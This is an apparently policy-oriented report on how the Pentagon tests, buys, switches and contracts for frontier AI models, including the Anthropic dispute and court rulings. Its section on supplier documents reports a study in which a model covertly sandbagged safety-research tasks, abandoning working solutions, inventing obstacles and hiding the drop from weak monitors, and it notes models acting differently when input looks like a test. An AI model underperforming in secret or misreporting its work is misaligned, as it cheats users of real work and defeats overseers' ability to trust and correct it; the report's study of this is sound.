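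The Marine Corps told GAO that responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems, where the division's summarizer would run. A council meant to help offices share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department, including the Joint Staff, told GAO that they had run into problems during that time that collaboration would have helped with. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage, but GAO still lists both recommendations as open.

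By a rough estimate, the Pentagon would need more than 280 full-time staff to test every model change, assuming that each of its 378 reported uses relies on a model that changes three times a year and that each change takes the full 500 hours to test. At 88 hours per change, it would need about 50. Many of those uses are narrow systems that change less often, and most need much lighter tests. A department with three million staff could manage the smaller number, but nobody has assigned those people.

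### What a supplier's own documents can establish

An office with few testers will tend to rely on suppliers' safety reports and test results. An Air Force respondent told GAO that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. Better documents would help, but two findings from this fall suggest that even detailed, honest ones have limits.

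Unlike a howitzer on a test range, a frontier model responds to hints about what its work is for, along with everything else in its input, so it may perform differently on two tasks that look identical to a tester. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, compared its GPT-6 Astra model on matched coding tasks. The model completed about 16 percent of the graded items when researchers framed the work as improving AI capabilities, and about 10 percent when they framed it as safety research. It did not disclose that it was doing worse work. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles.

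OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, and said that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. Its monitors mostly missed the behavior. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap, so a buyer who tested that model for this problem and assumed the results still applied would have been wrong about the new one.

OpenAI studied safety research, not military work, so it is a guess that a model would react the same way to intelligence reports. The Army can check this cheaply by giving the summarizer the same reports twice, once with instructions for planning an aid convoy and once for planning strikes, and comparing what it leaves out. Testers would usually need about 500 tasks with each set of instructions to detect a gap as large as the one OpenAI found. They should also make the test material look like ordinary reports, in case a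 model performs differently when the input looks like a test.

METR (October 2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed a safety report in which Anthropic claimed that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave much less credit to safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

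A conclusion that depends on a model's limited ability stops holding as ability grows, so the next release needs a new argument. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review of catastrophic risks at one company shows how much a reader's judgment can depend on access to evidence that the company does not publish. It is not evidence that Claude summarizes badly, and by October the Pentagon was moving its classified work off Anthropic's models anyway.

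A buyer can still learn a good deal from supplier documents. Admissions of faults are the most reliable part, because a company gains little by inventing them. OpenAI's report describes a specific behavior that testers can look for and that the company's monitors had mostly missed. Published scores are good enough for drawing up a shortlist. Testers can use descriptions of what changed between versions to decide where to begin, but not to decide when they have tested enough.

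A supplier's claim that a fault is absent deserves much less weight, particularly when the supplier does not describe how thoroughly it looked. The division should also check which product the document covers. The military version of ChatGPT is a custom build in its own environment, and the Pentagon is deploying models tuned for military work, so a report on the public product may not describe the one on the Secret network. The 2025 agreements already require companies to brief officials on how their models perform and to forecast risks. Officials could use those briefings to ask for the unpublished examples as well as the summary.

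### The audits due at the end of the year

Outside auditors could look at evidence that buyers never see. On September 29, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

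The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company then promised.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
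| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping its promises |

The companies promised to hire auditors by the end of the year, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors will also be in place a month before the minimum standards are. An auditor normally compares what a company does with a standard, but here the company will write the standard and pay the auditor. Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest, but they also have shared rules and a regulator.

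A good audit could still answer questions that the Army cannot, such as whether a supplier monitors its models as its documents describe, whether it tells customers about changes, and whether staff can release a new version without a safety review. Because the answers concern the company's habits, they should hold up better than any test score when the model changes. METR's experience suggests that auditors' access will matter more than their number, and auditors who see only what the public sees will add little.

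Auditors are unlikely to tell the division whether the summarizer loses reports, because they will not have the division's Secret traffic and the published commitments do not cover performance on a customer's task. An audit complements a program's own tests, and a program that relied on the audit to skip those tests would be misusing it.

The accord also covers only half of the companies that agreed in May to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia signed it. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection did not, although the first three may host models from companies that did. If the division's summarizer ran on a Reflection model, no promised audit would apply to it.

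The Pentagon could close that gap through its contracts. Michael oversees the Pentagon's AI office and is a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the deadlines. He could make an outside audit a condition of every classified AI agreement and require companies to give the Pentagon the full report, with the version of the model the auditors examined. The Army would then know which supplier's statements it could rely on and could spend its own 88 hours on the reports.

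## Can the Pentagon avoid depending on one supplier?

The Pentagon can replace a frontier model. In 2026 it moved most of its classified work off Anthropic's Claude, which had been the only frontier model publicly known to be used for that work. But the move took more than six months, even under a direct order from Hegseth, and Claude stayed in use in the meantime. Several companies can now supply the Pentagon with models, but far fewer can host them on classified networks or build the software around them. The Pentagon seems to be coming to depend on those companies.

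### How lock-in builds up

Lock-in usually grows as people build on a product, rather than from a single bad contract. With a frontier model, it starts with hosting. A model can run on a Secret network only after a company installs it in an accredited cloud, so the first supplier to get there has a big head start. According to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy*, Microsoft took 18 months to make OpenAI's GPT-4 available in its Top Secret cloud. A supplier that releases a model every four months would release four newer ones in that time. Claude cleared the Pentagon's hurdles for classified use in late 2024, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, and Palantir helped to host it.

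On paper, the Pentagon had an alternative to Claude, because it had also approved Microsoft's cloud version of OpenAI's technology. But people had apparently built their work on Claude, and an approved model is of little use as a backup if nobody has built anything on it.

Instructions written for one model can be hard to move to another. Suppose Claude tends to drop reports that repeat earlier ones, so the division's staff add a line telling it to keep every report from a named source. A rival model that never had this fault might follow the line too literally and produce a 40-page summary. The division could fix that in a few days, but Palantir had much more to fix. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that Palantir's Maven Smart System used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Code that Claude wrote will run without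 Claude, but a prompt or an agent usually needs adjusting and retesting for a new model.

The division might also pay the supplier to tune the model on the division's past summaries. Tuning produces a modified copy of the supplier's model, which the supplier would normally keep. As GAO explains, the government generally needs a license to use a company's intellectual property, but it can obtain data rights when it pays for some or all of the development. Companies built the frontier models with private money, so the Pentagon has little claim on them. It has a much better claim on the examples its own analysts wrote, and it could use those to tune a rival's model.

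After months with Claude, operators also know which of its outputs need a second look. When another model replaces it, they will still be checking for Claude's mistakes, but the new model will make different ones. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that she worried about slightly more automation bias early in a switch between models.

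Another supplier is the integrator, the company whose software sits between the officer and the model. An officer using Maven works in Palantir's software and may barely notice which model is behind it. That makes switching models easier for the officer but can keep the buyer from seeing which model it depends on. Software companies often build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that a tool it uses relies on Claude, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

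Most of these ties were probably still fairly loose in early 2026. Kahn described the military's Claude as closer to a chatbot on top of existing software than to an agent acting on its own. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* cites a source who said Claude was mainly used to sift and summarize intelligence reports, which is what the division wants its tool to do. A summarizer is one of the easier AI tools to replace. An agent that carries out twenty steps across six other systems would be much harder to replace, because a small change in how the model handles one step can disrupt all the later ones.

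### The move away from Claude

Hegseth announced the ban on February 27, after Anthropic refused to drop limits on how the military could use Claude. Memos obtained by Breaking Defense show that the deadline then slipped twice.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 27 | Hegseth allows six months for the removal, which would end on August 27. |
| March 6 | Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, sets a limit of 180 days, ending on September 2. |
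| April 2 | Davies issues a nearly identical memo that restarts the 180 days, so the deadline becomes September 29. |
| May 21 | The Air Force issues its own order. |
| July 9 | The Air Force Research Laboratory formally tells its contractors to report any use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and remove them by September 1. |
| September 10 | Michael says about 90 percent of the classified work has moved. |

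Paperwork took up much of this time. The Air Force took seven weeks to forward the April memo, in an order less than a page long. The laboratory's formal notice came more than four months after Hegseth's announcement and gave contractors less than eight weeks' notice, although some had heard earlier.

The technical work was slow to begin as well. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The Marine Corps could decide faster. One of its colonels said on March 20 that it would not use Claude in Maven, Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according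 to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

Michael told reporters in September that all the Maven and other Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, Vincent reported. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced since then that it finished. Michael did not explain whether his 90 percent counted systems, users or computing work. The remaining 10 percent might be a few forgotten programs or the ones that are hardest to change.

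Some systems may also be allowed to keep using Claude. Davies could grant exemptions for critical work with "no viable alternative", but only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have said how many exemptions she granted.

#### What it cost

Nobody seems to have published the total cost of replacing Claude. It would include Palantir's rebuilding, new security approvals, retesting and lost work. In March an official told Air Force Times that staff were using Microsoft Excel to do by hand some of the data searches that Claude used to do.

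Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated then that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. If Michael is right, most of the classified work took less than seven months. OpenAI's technology had already been through part of the process, and officials may have hurried approvals for a change the secretary had ordered. Saunders could still be right about some of the remaining systems.

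#### Whether the replacements are as good

Michael said the transition had "been great". He said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. But he had led the talks with Anthropic and oversees the Pentagon's AI office, so he is hardly neutral. In March an IT contractor had told Air Force Times that Claude "is the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Before the ban, even a senior administration official had described rival models as "just behind" in some respects, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026).

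Both accounts may be accurate. All the suppliers improved their models between March and September, and the Pentagon had little reason to keep installing new versions of Claude while removing it. Maven users may therefore have been comparing a new ChatGPT with an old Claude. A faster model is also not necessarily more accurate. There appears to be no independent public comparison of the models on military work, although the Pentagon could have made one cheaply before switching Claude off.

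Another official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The complaint was mostly about the software around the model. The official said they could not use GenAI.mil inside an inbox, build agents on it or connect other programs to it. But staff had built more than 100,000 agents on the portal by April, so the official may have meant agents that can work inside other programs.

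#### Two ways to read it

Advocates of adopting first can fairly say that switching models worked. Claude mattered most in Maven, and by Michael's account Palantir replaced it there while troops kept using the software. The Pentagon also ended up with several suppliers, which he called the "number one idea". He said relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading company can change every month.

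A skeptic would say this was about as favorable a test as the Pentagon could get. The secretary gave the order himself, and one official told Air Force Times that staff complied because "no one wants to end their career over this". The switch away from Claude still took more than half a year. Some staff delayed because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows, and contractors wondered whether to keep a quick way back in case the government and Anthropic settled their dispute. So far, keeping that option has not helped. The Next Web (October 2026) reported that a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk on September 25.

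The skeptic has the better argument about emergencies. Here the buyer ended the relationship and chose the timetable, whereas the usual worry is that a supplier will raise its price or leave. Claude stayed in use for operations against Iran after the ban, so staff could build the replacement while the old model still worked. If a supplier went bankrupt, or an attack took its servers offline, the division would not have seven months of overlap.

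### Older contracts with the same problem

The F-35 fighter is the best-known case of the Pentagon depending on one supplier because it lacked data rights. Lockheed Martin built both the jet and ALIS, the software that tracks each jet's repairs and spare parts, and the Pentagon did not secure rights to much of the technical data it would need to maintain them without the company. GAO reported in 2020 that one Air Force unit was spending more than 45,000 hours a year, the full-time work of about 22 people, on extra tasks and workarounds because ALIS did not work properly. The Pentagon announced a replacement that year but missed its goal of finishing it by the end of 2022. Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, said in 2023 that failing to obtain the jet's data had been a serious mistake.

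The division could make a smaller version of this mistake without noticing. After a year, its most valuable asset would be its record of what analysts corrected in the summaries and why. If that record existed only in the supplier's service, in a format no other tool could read, the division would have to rebuild it with the next supplier.

The Pentagon has also deliberately tried to rely on one cloud company. In 2018 it invited bids for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years, and argued that a single cloud would be simpler to run than several. Oracle sued before the award, and Amazon sued after Microsoft won it in October 2019. A judge halted the work in February 2020, and the Pentagon canceled the contract in July 2021. In December 2022 it signed Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to a successor, the Joint Warfighting Cloud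 Capability, under which they compete for orders with a shared ceiling of $9 billion.

The Pentagon had made the contract valuable enough to be worth years of litigation by choosing a single winner. The successor contract avoids that, but individual offices can still get locked in. An office usually picks one cloud for a given system, and moving the system later means copying the data, rebuilding connections and getting a new security approval. The same could happen with eight model suppliers, with companies competing across the department but each program tied to the one it chose first.

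The Army did better with its new infantry combat vehicle, the XM30, when it turned down targeting software priced at about $300,000 per vehicle per year. Over 20 years, the fees for the whole fleet would have come to more than $10 billion. The Army could refuse because it had not yet built the software into the vehicle. If it had already trained crews and finished live-fire tests with the software, the company could have asked for a higher price at the next renewal.

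A low introductory price can also make an agency dependent on one supplier. In 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. An agency that builds its daily work on the product will be in a weak position to negotiate when OpenAI wants a commercial price. Agencies should agree on the later price before anyone starts using the tool.

### Making the next switch easier

The Pentagon's most visible remedy is to offer several models in one place. DefenseScoop reported that Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on GenAI.mil in August. Chat users can now switch suppliers by picking another model from a menu.

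That does not help the summarizer much, because GenAI.mil is an unclassified portal and, the official told Vincent, other programs cannot connect to it. The division would need a gateway, software that takes each request in a standard format and passes it to whichever model the Army has chosen. Staff could then change models by changing one setting, though they would still have to adjust the instructions and test the results.

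Under Hegseth's January strategy, every system's design "must enable component replacement at commercial velocity". The Pentagon was pursuing modular design well before this strategy, according to Forecast International. A published interface is easy to specify for a radio, where a new part has to send and receive the same signals as the old one. But two AI models can share an interface and still differ in which reports they rank as important, so modular design lets the Pentagon replace a model but doesn't ensure that the replacement is safe.

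Hegseth's demand for new models within 30 days of release may even work against variety among suppliers, because it favors companies that already have approved clouds and staff who know the process. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that small AI firms began getting calls from generals and investors after the ban. Few of them could meet the 30-day schedule on a classified network.

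#### Terms to ask for

Data and model portability is mostly a matter of contract wording. For the summarizer, the useful terms would be:

- The Army owns its prompts, logs, corrections and test results, and can export them at any time in a common format.
- The Army may use the summaries and corrections to test or tune another company's model. Suppliers' commercial terms commonly forbid customers to train competing models on their output, so the Army has to ask for this.
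- The supplier gives at least six months' notice before retiring a model or ending the service, and keeps the old version running until then.
- The price for later years has a limit.

Agencies do not yet collect such terms for one another, so each office may have to work out this wording for itself.

The division's answer key may be the most useful thing for the Pentagon to own, because it can be used to test any company's model. Testing a rival's model would then take no longer than testing the current supplier's next release.

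#### Keeping a second model ready

The division could also keep another company's model tested and connected, which would add about 260 hours of expert work a year at three releases a year. If the division lost its only model and took six months to replace it, two analysts writing the summary by hand for eight hours each a night would spend about 2,900 hours. The second model is therefore worth having if the chance of losing the first in a given year is above roughly 9 percent. This crude estimate assumes the second model could take over at once. But the Pentagon lost Claude less than two years after the model reached classified networks, so a 9 percent risk does not look exaggerated.

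If the Army pays by usage, an idle second model costs almost nothing in fees. If it pays per user or per vehicle, it would pay for two models to do one job. But usage pricing makes the budget harder to predict, and a surge in reports during a crisis would raise the bill at the worst time to ask for more money.

#### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download a copy and run it on their own machines. The supplier cannot withdraw or change that copy. The Army could test a version once and keep it for years, avoiding the retesting that follows every update from a hosted service. OpenAI released two such models in August 2025, and Nvidia, one of the eight companies in the May agreements, publishes them too.

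The Pentagon is unlikely to accept the strongest open-weight models on a Secret network because they come from Chinese companies, and the American ones perform worse than the best hosted models. The Army would also have to find servers and engineers to run an open-weight model, and the Pentagon is short of both. Like any other model, an open-weight model can have flaws or hidden behavior, but no supplier would be obliged to fix them.

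An open-weight model would be a poor first choice for the summarizer but a good backup. If the main service fails, a summary that misses a few more reports is better than none, provided the division has measured how many more it misses. The same backup would be harder to justify for difficult work such as campaign planning, where an older model might be worse than no model.

### Depending on the platform instead

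Palantir came through the ban in a stronger position than any model company. It lost Claude, replaced it with other models and kept its customers. A source close to the company told Scientific American that "it's simple to swap out the models". This fits Michael's account of how early the Maven work moved.

The contract ceilings also suggest that the Pentagon depends more on Palantir than on any one model company. In 2025 the Pentagon capped its contracts with four AI model companies at $200 million each and Palantir's Maven contract at nearly $1.3 billion. That August the Army combined 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Army does not have to spend that much, and buying in bulk should get it better prices. But a newcomer would now have to displace Palantir, which had to sue the Army a decade ago for a chance to compete.

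Replacing a platform should be harder than replacing a model. The Pentagon has several approved models to choose from but no alternative to Maven, Palantir's platform. Maven turns raw data into linked records, such as a unit, its vehicles and every report that mentions them, and troops plan their work around those links. Another company that got the data might still need months or years to rebuild the links and the work processes that depend on them.

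All four companies that hold the Pentagon's shared cloud contract were also on the May list for classified networks. If the division's main model and its spare both ran in one company's cloud, a single outage or contract dispute would stop both. The spare should run in a different cloud or on the Army's own servers.

Platform companies spare each unit the work of connecting models to data, and a good platform lets troops change models with almost no disruption. Relying on a platform is reasonable if the Army could also leave it, which the Army could test fairly cheaply. Once a year, it could give another company the exported data and documentation for one Maven workflow and measure how long that company takes to rebuild it without Palantir's help.

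## Who decides how a purchased model may be used?

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic began over two limits on how Claude could be used, not over how well it worked. So far the Pentagon has mostly got its way. The companies that now supply its classified networks agreed to "lawful operational use", and a federal appeals court has upheld its exclusion of Anthropic. But another court struck down a parallel exclusion, ruling that it was punishment for speech, and the appeals case may not be over.

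### What each side wanted

Anthropic sold the military a version of Claude on looser terms than it gives commercial customers. By January 2026 those terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. They had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement.

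In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. In January Hegseth ordered a similar term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The term removes the supplier's limits and leaves only those set by law.

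Anthropic based its argument partly on reliability. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He said Anthropic set the limits because it knew how the model fails, not to second-guess military decisions. Aircraft makers set maximum speeds for similar reasons.

Amodei also argued that the law has fallen behind, because AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans". An agency that lawfully holds location records for millions of people could use a model to profile all of them overnight, while a few analysts could look up only a small number. Existing law might not forbid this, because nobody could do it when Congress wrote the statutes.

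The Pentagon's best argument is that the elected president and Congress should make such decisions, rather than a supplier's unelected executives. If surveillance law is out of date, Congress can change it. Letting companies impose humane limits would also let them impose foolish ones, and the next company might object to a particular war. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

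The limits also posed practical problems. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but an officer under attack would not want to phone a supplier first. By comparison, a pilot can exceed an aircraft's maximum speed in an emergency without asking the manufacturer. If each supplier set different limits, the division's staff would also have to know which model a tool used before they knew what they could ask it to do.

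Much of what restrains autonomous weapons is Pentagon policy rather than law, including Directive 3000.09, which the defense secretary can rewrite. A promise to obey the law therefore does not guarantee that today's rules will stay in place. Anthropic's limits were hard to enforce because the company could not see what the military asked Claude to do, so it might never have learned of a violation.

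### From the talks to the courts

A supply-chain risk designation is a legal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it can bar the supplier's products from military systems. The dates below come mainly from the California ruling and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 4, 2025 | Amodei and Michael begin three months of emails about contract terms. |
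| February 24, 2026 | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he will designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. |
| February 26 | Amodei says publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. |
| February 27 | Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth orders the designation and tells military contractors to end all business with the company. |
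| March 3 | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic under two different laws. |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in California over one designation and in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, over the other. |
| March 26 | Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocks the measures in her case. |
| April 8 | The D.C. Circuit declines to pause the other designation. |
| August 27 | Lin rules for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. |
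| September 25 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the other designation, 2-1. |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. |

The request was still pending in mid-November, and no later decision appears to be public. Morse (2026) argued on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this on the full court's reversal of rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a prediction.

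### Why the courts disagreed

Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. The courts had to decide whether the Pentagon could also label Anthropic a security risk and keep contractors from using Claude in their work for the military.

| Question | California ruling | D.C. Circuit ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Which law did the Pentagon use? | Section 3252 of Title 10, on the Pentagon's national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
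| Who can pose the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes, it covers covert sabotage and subversion | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was the procedure fair? | No, Anthropic had no notice or chance to respond beforehand | Yes, Anthropic got prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision |

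The difference in wording explains part of the split, since a judge could consistently read "an adversary" narrowly and "any person" broadly. But the two courts also gave opposite accounts of why the Pentagon acted, which no difference between the statutes explains.

In applying the 2018 law, the appeals court's majority looked at "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully control and "deny" to mean decline to allow, so neither word required bad intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deliberate subversion by "nefarious actors". Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) similarly objected that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats.

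The judges also emphasized different facts about Claude. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter the model mid-operation. Judge Lin found it undisputed that the company could not. Claude does not change once it is installed on military systems, and Anthropic cannot access it there. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every replacement before use. The government's lawyers dropped Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version.

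The D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied on behavior that Anthropic trains into the model, finding that these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. This could happen even if Anthropic had no remote switch, because the refusals are built into the model before delivery. In one such incident, according to Lin's ruling, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem once it found out.

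The judges also disagreed about a dispute over Claude's use in a military operation overseas. The majority wrote that the dispute, over whether Anthropic's terms barred that use, had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work as needed. In Lin's account, an unnamed Anthropic executive had raised questions about the use with a software vendor, and the record did not show the executive's reasons. Amodei told the Pentagon, before it acted against the company, that Anthropic had no objection.

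The majority's strongest point is that nobody can fully predict what such a model will do. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But that is true of every supplier's model, and the government conceded in California that Claude was technically no riskier than the others. The remaining difference was trust. The majority thought that refusing an essential term while keeping control over the model's training was reason enough for concern, but Lin did not think that bargaining hard in public made a company a potential saboteur.

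The Pentagon's own conduct is awkward for its case. Hegseth threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before he declared it a danger. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government could answer that a company may be both valuable and risky, and that accepting the term would have removed the risk, but its lawyers undercut that answer in California by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever its contract said.

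### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, as Huamani reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Google and xAI soon followed. Some OpenAI and Google employees disagreed with their employers' choice and filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity.

The public knows little about the exact terms of OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. In a leaked staff memo, Amodei dismissed a "safety layer" that the two had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival on the day his company lost the Pentagon's business, so his verdict deserves some caution. But the memo suggests that the deal included some kind of safeguard.

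The most detailed evidence comes from contract files that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. One version of OpenAI's agreement, labeled P00003, calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates".

A clause requiring minimal refusals would change how the model responds to requests, whereas "all lawful purposes" only stops a company from forbidding a use. The Pentagon has an ordinary reason to want such a clause, because the division's reports are full of bombings and casualties, and a summarizer that refused to process violent material would be useless. But "minimal" sets no measurable limit, and a refusal can be the last check on a bad request. In November, OpenAI found that one of its models sometimes did poor work without admitting it. A clause that counts only refusals would miss that behavior and could even reward it, though it is a worse fault than refusing.

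It is unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted the clause. Both sides signed a separate page on February 6 that records OpenAI's agreement to a version called P00003. OpenAI says that the file containing the clause was an early draft, that the company rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon removed it. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of the files it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the clause was in the signed contract. Hours later, after the reporter had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

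OpenAI's account is plausible, since agencies do sometimes release the wrong file, and the company issued a flat denial, which the signed contract could disprove. The confusion still shows a weakness of agreements outside the standard rules. Anyone can look up the FAR's standard clauses, so an outsider knows roughly what a standard contract contains without seeing it. An OTA's terms appear only in the document the two sides negotiated, so outsiders can't know them unless someone can establish which version was signed.

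Standard contracts can be secret too, and some details of military AI should be. But the Pentagon could usually publish each AI agreement's terms on what a model may do, with a version number and signing date, without revealing prices, networks or missions. This would also help its officers, who need to know which terms are in force when deciding what to ask the summarizer.

### The rule against switching a model off

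Trump's June memorandum addresses the fear behind Michael's warning by requiring agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations tied this rule directly to the Anthropic dispute, according to a Fudan University summary. Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements.

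The rule covers a supplier's ability to interfere as well as actual interference. A promise not to switch a model off may therefore fall short if the company runs the servers and could still do so. Based on Lin's findings, Claude on the classified networks already met most of this standard, because Anthropic handed over a fixed model that it could not access afterwards. A model that the supplier hosts and updates would be much harder to fit under the rule. The Pentagon could ask for a copy under its own control, or for a cloud company to hold the version that testers approved.

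The memorandum does not make clear whether the phrase about knowledge and approval applies to disabling a model or only to modifying one. If it applies only to modifying, a company may not keep the power to disable a model even if the government agrees to it. The memorandum also does not define "materially". A new filter that blocks one kind of request might count, and so might retiring an old model for commercial reasons, since troops could no longer use it. Nor does the rule clearly cover refusals that the supplier trained into the model before delivery. The sensible reading is that the government accepts those refusals when it approves a version, which gives testers a reason to look for them.

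### When the supplier finds a serious fault

Suppose the summarizer's supplier discovers that the model skips any report containing a certain phrase, and that hackers are sharing the phrase. If the supplier does nothing, an enemy could use the phrase to hide troop movements from the division.

The supplier might want to withdraw the model immediately. At two minutes a report, two officers splitting 300 reports could read them all by hand between midnight and about five. If nobody warns them and they discover at five that the tool has stopped working, the commander gets no summary.

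The supplier might prefer to patch the model. According to Lin, Anthropic cannot update Claude the way a company updates ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon then tests. A supplier that hosts its own service could add a filter or change the model's instructions within minutes. But a hurried filter might also discard harmless reports, and the division's testers would need about two days to check a new version properly.

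When a purchased model has a fault, the supplier understands the fault and the commander knows the mission, but neither knows both. Trump's rule lets the government decide whether to withdraw the model, which is reasonable because a withdrawal that protects one unit could leave another without help in the middle of a battle. Even for weapons, stopping first is not always safer, since the weapon might be shooting down missiles aimed at a base.

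The rule works only if someone in the government can answer quickly. The memorandum names no official to give approval, sets no deadline for an answer, and does not require the supplier to report the fault. It defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term in its orders, though the classified annex might use it.

Contracts could fix most of this, because nothing in the memorandum stops the government from approving certain actions in advance. For the summarizer, the agreement could say:

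- The supplier reports any serious fault within an hour to a duty officer who is available around the clock.
- The supplier may put a warning on users' screens immediately.
- The supplier may go back to the last version that testers approved, if that version does not have the fault.
- If the duty officer does not answer within a set time, a default applies. The summarizer keeps running with its warning, but a tool that is leaking Secret data shuts down.
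- If the Pentagon orders a faulty model to keep running, it does so in writing and takes responsibility for the result.

Without the last term, a company could be blamed for deaths it had tried to prevent. The memorandum's threat to end the contracts of companies that repeatedly act against its policies might also make a supplier slow to act. A single emergency patch should not count as repeated action, but a supplier's lawyers may not want to take that risk on short notice.

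### Did the dispute drive suppliers away?

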